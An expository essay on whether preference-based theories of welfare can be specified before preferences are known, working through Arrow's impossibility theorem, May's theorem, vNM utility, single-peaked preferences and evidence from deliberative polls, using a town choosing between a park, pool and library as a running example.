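# Whether preference-based welfare can be specified before anyone's preferences are known

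## What does it mean to specify welfare before knowing preferences?

Preference-based theories of welfare hold that an outcome is good for people to the extent that it gives them what they prefer. Philosophers discuss these theories as accounts of what makes a life go well for the person living it. Economists use them to judge a tax, a road or a health programme by how well it satisfies the preferences of the people it affects. Preference utilitarianism, a well-known example, holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total preference satisfaction.

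A preference-based theory of welfare takes people's preferences as an input and yields a judgement about which outcome is better. It contains no list of things worth having. A tax schedule similarly takes incomes as an input, and a legislature can enact one without knowing what any particular person earns. It seems that a philosopher could likewise state a theory of welfare in full and leave others to find out what people want. Whether the analogy holds depends on what stating the theory includes.

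### Preferences, pleasure and lists of goods

Derek Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, sorted theories of self-interest into three kinds, a division that is now standard. Hedonists hold that the best life for someone is the happiest one. Desire-fulfilment theorists hold that it is the one that best fulfils their desires. Objective list theorists hold that certain things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, mention understanding, accomplishment, deep relationships, freedom and beauty as candidates for such a list.

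The theories have different implications in some cases. Robert Nozick imagined a machine that would give a person whatever experiences she found most valuable, such as the experience of writing a great novel, without her knowing that she was on it. A simple hedonist must count her life as going well. On a desire theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* explains, her desire remains unfulfilled, because she wanted to write the book and only had the experience of writing it. An objective list theorist may also think that a hermit who has no wish for friends is still missing something good for him. A preference theorist has no reason to think so, unless perhaps the hermit would want friends if he knew what friendship was like.

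The same entry counters the preference theorist with Aristotle's remark that desire follows from opinion. People want to write a great novel because they think it worth doing, not the other way round. If that is right, preferences are at best evidence about what is good for people, and a theory that considers only preferences omits whatever they are evidence of.

Economists came to preferences for a different reason, which was the difficulty of measuring pleasure. Their predecessors had mostly explained decisions by how much pleasure each option would bring. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Vilfredo Pareto argued in 1909 that, since nobody could measure this accurately, social scientists should confine themselves to the order in which people rank things. Choices are also easier to observe than pleasures. Preference theory therefore owes much of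 its place in economics to the hope of getting data, even though it now looks as if it could do without them.

Philosophers who start from desire have their own reason to move to preference. Greaves and Lederman consider a theory on which welfare depends on how many of a person's desires are satisfied. Someone who strongly wants a good job and weakly wants a bicycle would satisfy one desire by getting either, so the theory implies that the bicycle would improve her life as much as the job. Preferences compare outcomes, so a theory based on them needs no separate measure of how strong each desire is. Because she prefers the job without the bicycle to the bicycle without the job, it correctly implies that the job would improve her life more.

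### Orderings, profiles and rules

A preference ordering is a complete and transitive ranking of options. Completeness means that, for any two options, a person finds one better or finds them equally good. Transitivity means that if she finds x at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then she finds x at least as good as z. The formal theory usually assumes that people's actual preferences always have these properties, but this is disputed.

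A profile is a list of preference orderings, one for each person. In *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* (1950), the economist Kenneth Arrow used the term "social welfare function" for a rule that assigns a social ranking of the options to each profile in its domain, the set of profiles it covers. Arrow did not generally require the domain to include every logically possible profile. For example, an economist who knows beforehand that people rank the options only by their own consumption needs a rule only for profiles of that kind.

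The less somebody knows about preferences in advance, the larger the domain of profiles the rule must handle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) describes searching for a rule when the options and the people are fixed but nobody has yet gathered the people's preferences. The rule has to work "no matter what these preferences turn out to be". Arrow's theorem concerns how much one can require of a rule at that stage.

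### Utility numbers

Economists often represent an ordering by numbers, which they call utilities. An ordinal utility function gives a higher number to a preferred option and equal numbers to options that the person finds equally good. Only the order of the numbers matters, so if a traveller ranks Cardiff above Bangkok and Bangkok above Amsterdam, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 100, 2 and 1.

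Ordinal numbers are therefore no use for comparing gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two gambles at even odds. The first has outcomes with ordinal utilities 2 and 4, which average 3, and the second has outcomes with utilities 0 and 5, which average 2.5. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps the four outcomes in the same order, but the second gamble's average becomes 5, higher than the first gamble's.

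John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, like Frank Ramsey before them, obtained more informative numbers by considering preferences over the gambles themselves. Suppose the traveller is indifferent between a certain trip to Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. Set Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1. The expected utility of the lottery, which is the sum of each prize's utility multiplied by its chance, is then

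1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4.

The traveller finds Bangkok exactly as good as the lottery, so Bangkok also gets 3/4. Numbers whose expected values rank gambles in a person's order of preference are called von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utilities.

The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5 instead, the lottery has an expected value of 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 5 = 4, so Bangkok gets 4. Each old number u becomes u′ = 4u + 1. Both scales give the same ranking of all gambles. For example, a coin toss between Amsterdam and Cardiff has an expected value of 1/2 on the old scale and 3 on the new one, which is below Bangkok on both. The step from Amsterdam up to Bangkok is also three times the step from Bangkok up to Cardiff on both scales.

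But Amsterdam's value is zero on the old scale and above zero on the new one, and Cardiff is worth a third more than Bangkok on the old scale but only a quarter more on the new one. The traveller's preferences give no reason to favour either scale on these points. Celsius and Fahrenheit differ in the same way, with different zeros and degrees of different sizes. Multiplying all of a person's vNM utilities by any positive number and adding any constant gives another set that represents their preferences equally well. Since this can be done separately for each person, we cannot tell from the numbers alone whether one person gains more than another.

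### A park or a pool

Suppose a town's three residents must choose between a park and a pool for its one vacant lot. Each strictly prefers one to the other, and the option that more of them prefer wins. Each resident has two possible preferences, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 profiles, and the whole rule fits in a table.

| Row | Resident 1 prefers | Resident 2 prefers | Resident 3 prefers | Majority verdict |
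|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | park | park | park | park |
| 2 | park | park | pool | park |
| 3 | park | pool | park | park |
| 4 | park | pool | pool | pool |
| 5 | pool | park | park | park |
| 6 | pool | park | pool | pool |
| 7 | pool | pool | park | pool |
| 8 | pool | pool | pool | pool |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* has the same eight rows, with votes written as 1 and −1. It treats the rule as simply such a table, which maps profiles to verdicts and gives no instructions for cases outside its domain. If residents could also be indifferent, the table would need 27 rows. If the town knew that residents 1 and 2 always agree, it could delete rows 3 to 6.

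Anyone can write this table before speaking to any residents, but which row the town is in depends on the residents and can't be learned from the table.

The table could also have "park" in every row. Arrow called this kind of rule the Platonic case, after the philosophical tradition that treats the social good as independent of what individuals desire. The residents' preferences make no difference to the verdict, so the town could follow the rule without a poll. That also means the rule isn't preference-based, and is closer to an objective list of what is good for people. Arrow excluded such rules by requiring that, for any two options, some set of individual preferences would lead society to rank the first above the second. A preference theorist therefore needs verdicts that vary with what people want, and has to ask how much of that variation anyone can specify in advance.

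### Four meanings of the question

Specifying welfare before knowing anyone's preferences may mean stating a rule that bases welfare on preferences, justifying that rule, defining what counts as a preference, or applying the rule to a real choice. Whether it can be done may depend on which of these is meant.

Specifying the rule means giving a verdict for every profile of preferences that might occur. With two options, the town's three residents have only eight possible profiles, so a table of eight rows is enough. With three options, each resident has six possible strict orderings, which makes 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 profiles, and the rule has to be stated as a formula instead of a list. A theorist who finds no acceptable formula for all 216 might restrict the rule to fewer profiles, but she would then be relying on some knowledge of preferences, namely that the excluded profiles will not occur.

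A complete table is not yet a reason to use that table. If ties are possible verdicts, each of the eight rows can end in three ways, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 different tables. Kenneth May proved in 1952 that, for a choice between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions, and in the town the effect of each condition is easy to follow:

- The rule must cover all eight rows, which leaves the full 6,561 tables.
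- It must treat the residents alike, so that only the number of votes for the park matters. That number can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which leaves 3⁴ = 81 tables.
- It must treat the options alike, so that reversing everyone's vote reverses the verdict. The verdicts for three votes and for two votes then fix those for none and for one, and 9 tables remain.
- A change of vote towards an option must never count against it, and must break a tie in its favour. Only majority rule passes.

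This argument uses no information about what the residents want, whereas anyone who defends majority rule on utilitarian grounds has to know or assume something about the residents' stakes. Majority rule produces the greatest total utility if every resident has the same amount at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey showed in 2010 that when stakes differ, the rule that produces the greatest total weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. Suppose that utility can be compared between people, and that resident 1 would gain 5 from having the park rather than the pool, while residents 2 and 3 would each gain 1 from having the pool rather than the park. The park then produces more total utility, although the verdict in row 4 is the pool.

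Specifying welfare also requires saying what makes "park" or "pool" the right entry under a resident's name. In 1938, the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice, without reference to mental states. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on decision theory, most philosophers and decision theorists instead regard a preference as a judgement that explains choice. If preference is simply choice, and a person must choose something, then her preferences are automatically complete. But if preference is judgement, her preferences can be incomplete, because she may tick "park" on a ballot without having any view about which option is better.

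Preferences can also rest on mistakes. Greaves and Lederman describe Ahmed, who wants to catch the 7pm train and prefers to leave home at 6 because he wrongly believes that leaving at 6.30 would be too late. A preference theorist will not want to conclude that leaving at 6 is better for him, and so will look to the preferences he would have if he were rational and informed. In the town, suppose resident 1 wants the park, resident 2 wants the pool, and resident 3 wants the pool only because she wrongly believes it will be heated. The table is the same whether we use their actual preferences, which put them in row 4, where the pool wins, or their informed preferences, which put them in row 3, where the park wins.

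Theorists also differ over whether every preference counts. Greaves and Lederman accept that a theory of a person's own welfare should count only self-regarding preferences, since a wish to give to charity may have little to do with the donor's own good. Arrow let individuals rank states of society by any standard they thought relevant, and held that deciding which preferences matter is itself a value judgement. It may be possible to settle such definitions before knowing anyone's preferences, but doing so risks bringing in a view about what is good for people. Greaves and Lederman exclude any test of rationality that rests on a prior claim about what is good for the person, such as that a life spent counting blades of grass is worthless, because a preference-based theory would then rely on some other theory of the good.

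Finally, to apply the rule and build something, the town needs elicitation, which means finding out what people prefer by asking them or observing their choices. Two matching answers are enough in this case, because the third resident can no longer change the verdict. With no answers, the town has four rows in favour of the park and four in favour of the pool.

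## Can one rule cover every possible set of rankings?

Suppose someone proposes a library as a third option for the town's vacant lot, alongside the park and the pool. Majority rule still ranks each pair of options, but the three results can form a cycle. Let resident 1 rank the options park, pool, library; resident 2 rank them pool, library, park; and resident 3 rank them library, park, pool. Then two residents prefer the park to the pool, two prefer the pool to the library, and two prefer the library to the park. Whatever the town builds, a majority would rather have something else. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this "paradox of voting" in 1785.

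In a town of three residents ranking three options, the paradox is fairly rare. Majority rule produces a cycle in 12 of the 216 profiles of strict orderings and ranks the options consistently in the other 204. But a theorist who states the rule before hearing from the residents can't tell whether their profile is one of the 12. She could look for another rule. Three options have 13 possible rankings if we allow ties, so there are 13²¹⁶ ways to assign a social ranking to each of the 216 profiles, a number with 241 digits.

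Nobody could check every possible set of rankings one at a time. Le Breton and Weymark (2002), in *Arrovian Social Choice Theory on Economic Domains*, credit Arrow with listing some appealing properties and asking whether any procedure could have them all, whereas earlier writers had studied particular procedures, such as majority rule. His 1950 paper was the first exact treatment of the question. He wrote that he was concerned only with its formal aspects, meaning whether one could construct a procedure that leads from known individual tastes to social decisions and satisfies certain natural conditions. The tastes are known when somebody applies the procedure, but the conditions also concern what it would yield if the tastes were different.

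### Ignorance and the size of the domain

Majority rule is good enough for someone who knows that the 12 troublesome profiles will not occur. Arrow allowed for such knowledge in 1950 by requiring a social ranking only for "admissible" profiles, those consistent with "our a priori assumptions about the empirical possibilities".

In *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), Arrow wrote that if we don't want to require any prior knowledge of tastes before specifying the rule, it "will have to be defined for every logically possible set of individual orderings" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). This condition, called unrestricted domain, expresses the position of a theorist who wants to settle the rule before finding out what people want. For the town, the rule would have to cover 13 × 13 × 13 = 2,197 profiles, counting those with ties.

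Knowing a little about people's preferences may not help her much. Arrow's 1950 paper assumes that people care only about their own consumption and prefer more of each good to less. Suppose that two people divide ten units each of two goods. The first person might get 5 units of one good and 1 of the other, or 4 and 2, or 3 and 3, and the second person gets the rest. Between any two of these divisions, each person gets more of one good but less of the other. So the paper's assumptions don't rule out any of the 13 rankings of the three divisions for either person.

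The unrestricted domain condition concerns only variety in preferences, so a rule can satisfy it even if there are just two options. Someone writing a rule for elections in general, without knowing who will stand or vote, also needs it to work for every list of candidates and voters. The theorem still affects her, because if no rule is satisfactory for one fixed list, presumably none is satisfactory for all lists.

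### The conditions

Let x Rᵢ y mean that person i finds x at least as good as y, and x Pᵢ y that she strictly prefers x. Without subscripts, R and P refer to the social ranking that the rule f assigns to a profile. The table gives the now-standard form of the conditions Arrow restated in the second edition of his book, in 1963. His own independence condition concerned society's choice from a set of available options, whereas the standard version compares two options at a time.

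| Condition | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | The rule gives a result for every possible profile. | f is defined for every list (R₁, …, Rₙ) of orderings of the options. |
| Social ordering | The result is always a complete and transitive ranking. | For all x, y and z, x R y or y R x; and if x R y and y R z, then x R z. |
| Weak Pareto | If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, it ranks higher socially. | If x Pᵢ y for every i, then x P y. |
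| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | If nobody's preference between two options changes, their social ranking doesn't change either. | If Rᵢ and Rᵢ′ agree on x and y for every i, then R and R′ agree on x and y. |
| Non-dictatorship | No one person's strict preferences always prevail. | There is no i such that, for all x and y and every profile, x Pᵢ y implies x P y. |

In 1950, Arrow derived the Pareto condition, rather than assuming it, from independence, citizens' sovereignty and positive association. Citizens' sovereignty excludes the Platonic case. Positive association requires that if an option rises or stays put in everyone's ranking, and nothing else changes, it still ranks socially above every option it ranked above before. For any two options x and y, citizens' sovereignty guarantees that some profile puts x socially above y. If x then moves to the top of everyone's ranking,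 it stays socially above y by positive association. Everyone now prefers x to y, so by independence x must rank socially above y in every profile in which everyone prefers x to y.

James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow, by requiring a transitive social ranking, was transferring a property of individual choice to collective choice. Arrow replied in 1963 that transitivity makes a collective choice independent of the path taken to it. The residents whose preferences form a cycle can reach different results by different paths. If they first compare the park with the pool and the pool with the library, the park and the pool advance, and the park then wins. If they first compare the park with the library and the pool with the library, the library and the pool advance, and the pool then wins. A theory of welfare that worked this way would make the best outcome depend on the order in which somebody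 happened to compare the options.

### The proof for two people and three options

Arrow proved that no rule meets all these conditions when there are more than two options. His 1950 paper gives the argument for two people and three options, x, y and z. The version below follows the paper's outline but takes its steps from a textbook chapter, *Arrow's impossibility result*, because those steps work with the conditions in the table above.

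We first show that a person who gets her way in a single disagreement gets her way in everything. Suppose person 1 prefers x to y, person 2 prefers y to x, and x ranks socially above y. By independence, x ranks socially above y in every profile where they disagree this way, wherever z comes in their rankings.

Let person 1 rank x above y and y above z, and let person 2 rank y above both x and z. The social ranking puts x above y by our supposition, and y above z by the Pareto condition, since both people prefer y to z. It therefore puts x above z by transitivity. By independence, the social ranking of x and z can depend only on how the two people rank that pair, and we haven't specified how person 2 ranks it. So whenever person 1 prefers x to z, x ranks socially above z, whatever person 2 prefers.

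The same reasoning applies to the remaining pairs, using other profiles. Each row of the table does not specify how person 2 ranks the pair in the last column.

| Step | Person 1 ranks | Person 2 ranks | Social ranking | Person 1 now always prevails for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x, y, z | y above x and z | x above y (supposition), y above z (Pareto) | x over z |
| 2 | z, x, y | z and y above x | z above x (Pareto), x above y (supposition) | z over y |
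| 3 | y, x, z | y and z above x | y above x (Pareto), x above z (step 1) | y over z |
| 4 | y, z, x | z above x and y | y above z (step 3), z above x (Pareto) | y over x |
| 5 | z, y, x | z and x above y | z above y (Pareto), y above x (step 4) | z over x |
| 6 | x, z, y | z above x and y | x above z (step 1), z above y (Pareto) | x over y |

Person 1 now prevails on all six ordered pairs, which makes her a dictator. The same argument would make person 2 a dictator if he ever prevailed in a disagreement. So if neither person is a dictator, any two options that they strictly rank in opposite orders must tie.

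No rule can follow unanimous preferences, treat every disagreement as a tie, and still give a transitive social ranking for every set of individual rankings. Suppose person 1 ranks the options x, y, z and person 2 ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so x is socially above y. They disagree about y and z, so y and z tie. By transitivity, x is above z. But they also disagree about x and z, so x and z must tie, which is a contradiction.

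We can extend the argument to the town's three residents. Suppose that residents 1 and 2 together prevail over resident 3 when they both prefer the park to the pool. Suppose also that the residents have Condorcet's rankings again, from best to worst: park, pool, library for resident 1; library, park, pool for resident 2; and pool, library, park for resident 3. The park is then above the pool in the town's ranking. If the library is also above the pool, resident 2 has prevailed alone. If it isn't, the pool is at least as good as the library, so the park is above the library, and resident 1 has prevailed alone. In both cases one person has prevailed against everyone else, and the steps in the table show that this person is a dictator. With more people, we start from the whole population, which prevails by the Pareto condition, and find smaller and smaller groups that prevail until we reach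 one person.

Unrestricted domain lets us choose these profiles freely. If we knew that neither of two people would ever put z first, for example, only step 1 would still work in full. Steps 2 and 5 use profiles in which person 1 puts z first, steps 4 and 6 use profiles in which person 2 does, and step 3 has to cover the case in which person 2 does. But the proof doesn't require all 169 profiles of two people's rankings, so a theorist may gain nothing by excluding a few at random.

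### Blau's correction

Arrow's first statement of the theorem required only that people be free to rank some set of three options in any way. In 1957 Julian Blau found an error in it, which Le Breton and Weymark describe as minor.

A small example shows how the original wording can fail. Suppose two people may rank x, y and z as they like, but a fourth option, w, is so divisive that each of them puts it either first or last. Let the social ranking copy person 1's ranking of x, y and z, and put w first or last according to person 2. This rule always gives a complete and transitive ranking and respects unanimous preferences, and its ranking of any two options depends only on people's preferences between those two. Person 1 dictates the ranking of x, y and z but has no say over w, so neither person dictates the whole ranking. If w can come anywhere in people's rankings, however, the rule can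 produce a cycle. Person 2 might put w below x but above y, while person 1 puts x below y. The rule would then rank x above w, w above y and y above x.

Blau published a corrected theorem. Arrow's 1963 version does not need one of Blau's conditions, and it requires a ranking for every logically possible profile of all the options. In *A Note on the General Possibility Theorem of the Social Welfare Function*, Murakami (1961) objected that Blau's revision rested on far stronger assumptions than Arrow's original and so seemed to lose much of its practical significance, but he argued that the essence of Arrow's reasoning survived. The stronger domain condition adds no requirement for a theorist who assumes nothing about preferences, since she already had to cover every profile.

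### Points voting

Many clubs elect their officers by a method that meets every condition except independence. Each voter ranks the candidates, each position earns a fixed number of points, and the candidate with the most points wins. Arrow considers three voters and four candidates, with 4 points for first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth. Voters 1 and 2 rank the candidates in the order x, y, z, w, and voter 3 ranks them in the order z, w, x, y.

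| Candidate | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
| y | 3 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| z | 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| w | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |

Candidate x wins with 10 points, and z comes second with 8. If y withdraws, the three remaining places are worth 3, 2 and 1 points. Candidate x then gets 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 points and z gets 2 + 2 + 3 = 7, so they tie. Arrow found it unreasonable that the withdrawal of y, whom every voter ranks below x, should deprive x of an outright win.

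Arrow supported independence with a similar case, in which a candidate dies after the poll. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, nobody's preferences change when a candidate dies, and the condition compares profiles in which preferences differ. The condition itself is breached if y stays on the ballot and voters 1 and 2 move y to the bottom, so that they rank the candidates x, z, w, y. With the original points, x still gets 4 + 4 + 2 = 10, but z now gets 3 + 3 + 4 = 10. The clear win for x over z has become a tie, although no voter has changed how they rank the two.

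### Should other preferences be irrelevant?

Critics of independence object mainly that it makes a rule ignore preferences that matter. Marc Fleurbaey gave an example in 2007 that uses only rankings. Ann has ten apples and two oranges, Bob has three apples and eleven oranges, and we ask whether it would be better to move one apple and one orange from Bob to Ann. Both people are selfish and like both fruits, so Ann favours the move and Bob opposes it.

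Suppose first that Ann and Bob each find the two original baskets equally good. Neither envies the other now, but Bob would envy Ann after the transfer, which seems a reason not to make it. Suppose instead that they would each find the two baskets equally good after the transfer. Then Ann envies Bob now, which seems a reason to make the transfer. The cases differ in how Ann and Bob feel about having each other's baskets, but their preferences for and against the transfer are the same in both. Independence treats the difference as irrelevant and requires the same social ranking in both cases, so a rule that satisfies it can't prefer the envy-free division each time.

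Arrow had a reply to arguments of this kind. Suppose people have agreed on a fair distribution of bread and wine, in which wine-lovers get more wine and less bread than abstainers, and then all the wine is destroyed. Arrow thought the wine-lovers should not now get more than an equal share of the bread, because "desires in conflict with reality are not entitled to consideration". He acknowledged that this was a value judgement.

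The reply is persuasive about compensation for lost wine, but it doesn't answer Fleurbaey's case, in which nobody asks for an unavailable basket. Ann's attitude to Bob's basket matters because it shows how her share compares with his by her own standards, even if they couldn't swap. A preference theorist who cares about fair shares and has only rankings to work with has good reason to keep that information. Independence can also exclude preferences about options that are available. Gerry Mackie pointed out that in the American presidential election of 2000, it would make voters' views of Ralph Nader irrelevant to whether Al Gore ranked above George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

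In 1963 Arrow added the argument that we might hope to observe people's preferences among the options society can actually choose from, but have no way to observe their preferences among the others. At most this supports ignoring unavailable options, and the theorem needs more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Arrow's Theorem*, Arrow's wording left it unclear whether his condition concerned one particular set of options or every set, but the proof requires the condition to hold for every set, including every pair. The demand for observability also has a history in philosophy. The lecture *Individual and Social Welfare* (2022) describes how the logical positivists' view that only verifiable statements are meaningful spread to economics, and calls its application to welfare unreflective and harmful.

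Another defence of independence is that it discourages dishonest voting. Under points voting, a voter can help her favourite by insincerely ranking its closest rival last, and Iain McLean argued in 2003 that voting methods without independence are open to gross manipulation. This is a strong consideration when designing an election. It matters less for a theory of welfare, which takes people's real preferences as its input, but it matters again when somebody has to find out what those preferences are.

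### What the theorem leaves open

Arrow's theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule whose only information about preferences is people's rankings can cover every profile, always return a complete and transitive ranking, and satisfy the Pareto condition, independence and non-dictatorship. Adding facts about the options themselves doesn't avoid this result. The conditions allow a rule to depend on whether an option is equal or respects rights, but any rule that meets all the conditions except non-dictatorship still has a dictator, and such facts can make a difference only where the dictator is indifferent.

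Some rules do cover every profile, and the theorem doesn't rule them out. Points voting is one, if options that tie in a person's ranking share the points for their places. Anyone can write it down in full before any preferences are known, and it gives a ranking in all 2,197 of the town's profiles, including those where majority rule produces a cycle. Its drawback is that how it ranks the park against the pool may depend on what residents think of the library. Fleurbaey also recommends a compromise, which lets the social ranking of two options depend on people's preferences between them and on which other options each person considers exactly as good as one of the two. Some rules satisfy this weaker condition together with Arrow's other conditions.

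Relaxing the demand for a transitive social ranking achieves less. Allan Gibbard showed in 1969 that if strict social preference must be transitive but social indifference need not be, every rule that meets Arrow's other conditions gives power to a group of oligarchs. One option ranks strictly above another whenever all the oligarchs strictly prefer it, and never when any oligarch strictly prefers the other. If the group has one member, that person is a dictator. If it includes all three of the town's residents, each has a veto, and two options tie whenever residents have opposed strict preferences about them, so the rule does little to settle the disagreements that made the town want one.

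Other possibilities are to restrict the domain, which takes some knowledge of preferences, or to give the rule more information than rankings contain, such as the strength of preferences. Even grades can be enough. Suppose the residents in Condorcet's cycle grade the options like this:

| Option | Resident 1 | Resident 2 | Resident 3 | Middle grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park | excellent | poor | acceptable | acceptable |
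| Pool | good | good | poor | good |
| Library | poor | acceptable | good | acceptable |

If we rank options by their middle grade, the pool comes first and the other two tie. With an odd number of people, this rule covers every possible profile of grades and satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, once we restate them for grades. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, who developed a refined version of the rule from 2007, insist that people must share a common language of grades. Without one, the result can change even when nobody's ranking does. If resident 1 were a stricter judge and called the pool merely acceptable, for example, all three options would tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, if people's grading standards may differ very widely, their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a close variant of Arrow's impossibility result returns.

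## Does knowing the preferences first make a rule easier to find?

Arrow's theorem applies to rules that must work for any preferences people might have. A theorist who knows more about people's preferences can use that knowledge in two ways. She can restrict the domain to preference profiles that might actually occur and look for a rule that works for those. Or she can wait until she knows everyone's actual preferences and rank the options for that one profile, without committing to a ranking for any other.

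### Options on a line

Suppose the town has settled on the pool and must decide whether to spend 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 million dollars on it. Each resident has a favourite amount, and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Economists call such preferences single-peaked, and Duncan Black showed in 1948 that majority rule works well with them.

| Resident | Ranking of amounts, best to worst |
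|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 2, 5, 1 |
| 3 | 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 |

Resident 2's favourite, 3 million, lies between the other two residents' favourites. It beats 1 and 2 million because residents 2 and 3 both prefer it, and it beats 4 and 5 million because residents 1 and 2 do. If we remove 3 million, the residents' favourites among the remaining amounts are 1, 4 and 5 million, so 4 million is now in the middle and beats the rest in the same way. Repeating this step gives the full majority ranking, 3, 4, 2, 5, 1, with no cycle.

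The argument works for any odd number of voters if nobody is indifferent between two amounts. The middle favourite beats any smaller amount because the middle voter and everyone whose favourite is at least as large prefer it, and together they are more than half the voters. By the same reasoning, it also beats any larger amount. Everyone's preferences remain single-peaked when we remove the winner, so we can repeat the step until we have ranked all the options.

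With an even number of voters, the result can fail because of ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a two-voter example, adapted here to the pool. One voter ranks the amounts 2, 3, 1 and the other ranks them 1, 2, 3. Under majority rule, 1 million ties with both 2 and 3 million, although both voters prefer 2 to 3. One remedy, which goes back to Hervé Moulin (1980), is to add a "phantom" voter with a fixed single-peaked ranking to break the ties. The theorist has to choose that ranking herself, and her choice can affect which option wins.

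To use Black's result, she needs to know only that some common line fits everyone's rankings, not what anyone's favourite is. With three options, the one in the middle of the line is then nobody's last choice. When the residents' rankings of the park, the pool and the library formed a cycle, each option was somebody's last choice. This happens in 48 of the town's 216 strict profiles, and 12 of those 48 produce cycles. Assuming a common line therefore excludes every cycle, along with 36 profiles that don't produce one.

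Knowing that people are selfish helps much less. Suppose the three residents divide six slices of cake, and each cares only about her own share. In division x they get 3, 2 and 1 slices respectively, in y they get 2, 1 and 3, and in z they get 1, 3 and 2. Residents 1 and 2 prefer x to y, residents 1 and 3 prefer y to z, and residents 2 and 3 prefer z to x. We know everyone's ranking of the three divisions without asking, but majority rule still produces a cycle.

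Other economic assumptions do little better. *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences* (Brandl and Brandt, 2017) quotes Le Breton and Weymark's conclusion, from a 2011 survey, that such assumptions offer no satisfactory escape from Arrow's result unless the options lie on one dimension and preferences are single-peaked. A pool budget may meet both conditions, but questions about who gets what usually don't.

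### How often do majorities cycle?

If the town's 216 strict profiles are all equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 1 in 18. With random rankings, the chance rises as we add voters or options. But people's preferences aren't random, and many other distributions make cycles much rarer.

List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, cite five works from 2000 to 2006 arguing that cycles are rare in practice, but add that the literature as a whole had not yet accepted this. The evidence they cite therefore suggests that cycles occur less often than 1 in 18 in real elections and surveys, but it doesn't provide an agreed rate.

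They also tested the idea that cycles might be rare because discussion leads people to see the options as lying on a common line. People who talk about electricity supply, for example, may come to see that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but more expensive, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. They can then disagree about which option is best but agree on where each one lies on the line.

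The data came from nine Deliberative Polls, which covered thirteen issues. In these events, organisers interview a random sample of people, bring them together for a weekend of small-group discussions and sessions with experts, and then ask the same questions again. For each issue, List and colleagues calculated the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single line. This share rose by about 10 percentage points on average, and by a rough test the change was statistically significant on nine issues.

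Participants' first choices became slightly more dispersed on average, so growing agreement doesn't explain the rise. Learning may partly explain it. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, the share rose by about 15 points among the participants who knew more at the end, and by 5 points among the others.

The effect did not appear on the three issues that had already received the most public attention: the Australian republic, the British monarchy and an airport in New Haven. List and colleagues had predicted this because they expected earlier public discussion to have brought preferences close to a common line. Before the weekend, 75 per cent of participants fitted one line on these issues, compared with 49 per cent on the seven least prominent ones.

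But the prominent issues had three options each and the least prominent ones had four, which accounts for most of the gap. With three options and no ties, some line always fits at least two thirds of people, because the option that the fewest people rank last can go in the middle. With four options the minimum is one third. Measured from these minimums, both groups of issues started only about a quarter of the way to a perfect fit, so earlier discussion had apparently done little to organise opinion on the prominent issues. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, Rafiee Rad and Roy also argue, partly from computer simulations, for qualifying the claim that deliberation produces single-peaked preferences.

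Even where deliberation prevents cycles, it does so by changing preferences. On eight of the thirteen issues, the option that no other could beat in a majority vote was different after the weekend of discussion. A theorist who relies on discussion to prevent cycles therefore has to decide that people's preferences after discussion are the ones that count for their welfare.

### Knowing how people rank gambles

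Brandl and Brandt restrict the domain by limiting how people compare lotteries over the basic options, without assuming anything about how people rank the options themselves. They assume that if we draw one prize from each of two lotteries, a person prefers the lottery more likely to give the prize she ranks higher. Her ranking of the options then determines her ranking of all lotteries.

If we stop requiring transitivity and assume some conditions on the variety of preferences, this is the largest domain on which a rule can satisfy the Pareto condition and independence while treating everyone alike. The only rule that qualifies is what Brandl and Brandt call pairwise utilitarianism. To compare two lotteries, we draw a prize from each and pick a person at random. The first lottery ranks higher if that person is more likely to prefer its prize than to prefer the other.

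The rule gives a sensible result for the cycle over the park, the pool and the library. Compare the park with a lottery that gives each option a 1/3 chance. If the lottery yields the park, the outcomes are the same. If it yields the pool, two out of three residents prefer the park, and if it yields the library, two out of three prefer the library. These two cases cancel out, so the lottery ties with the park. It also ties with the pool and the library, and no other lottery beats it. The same method could divide a budget between competing proposals, although the assumptions would then rule out diminishing returns to spending.

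One drawback of this result is that the social ranking of the three basic options still forms a cycle, although the rule guarantees that there is always a best choice once mixtures are available. Another drawback is that people's preferences over lotteries can't reflect how much they care.

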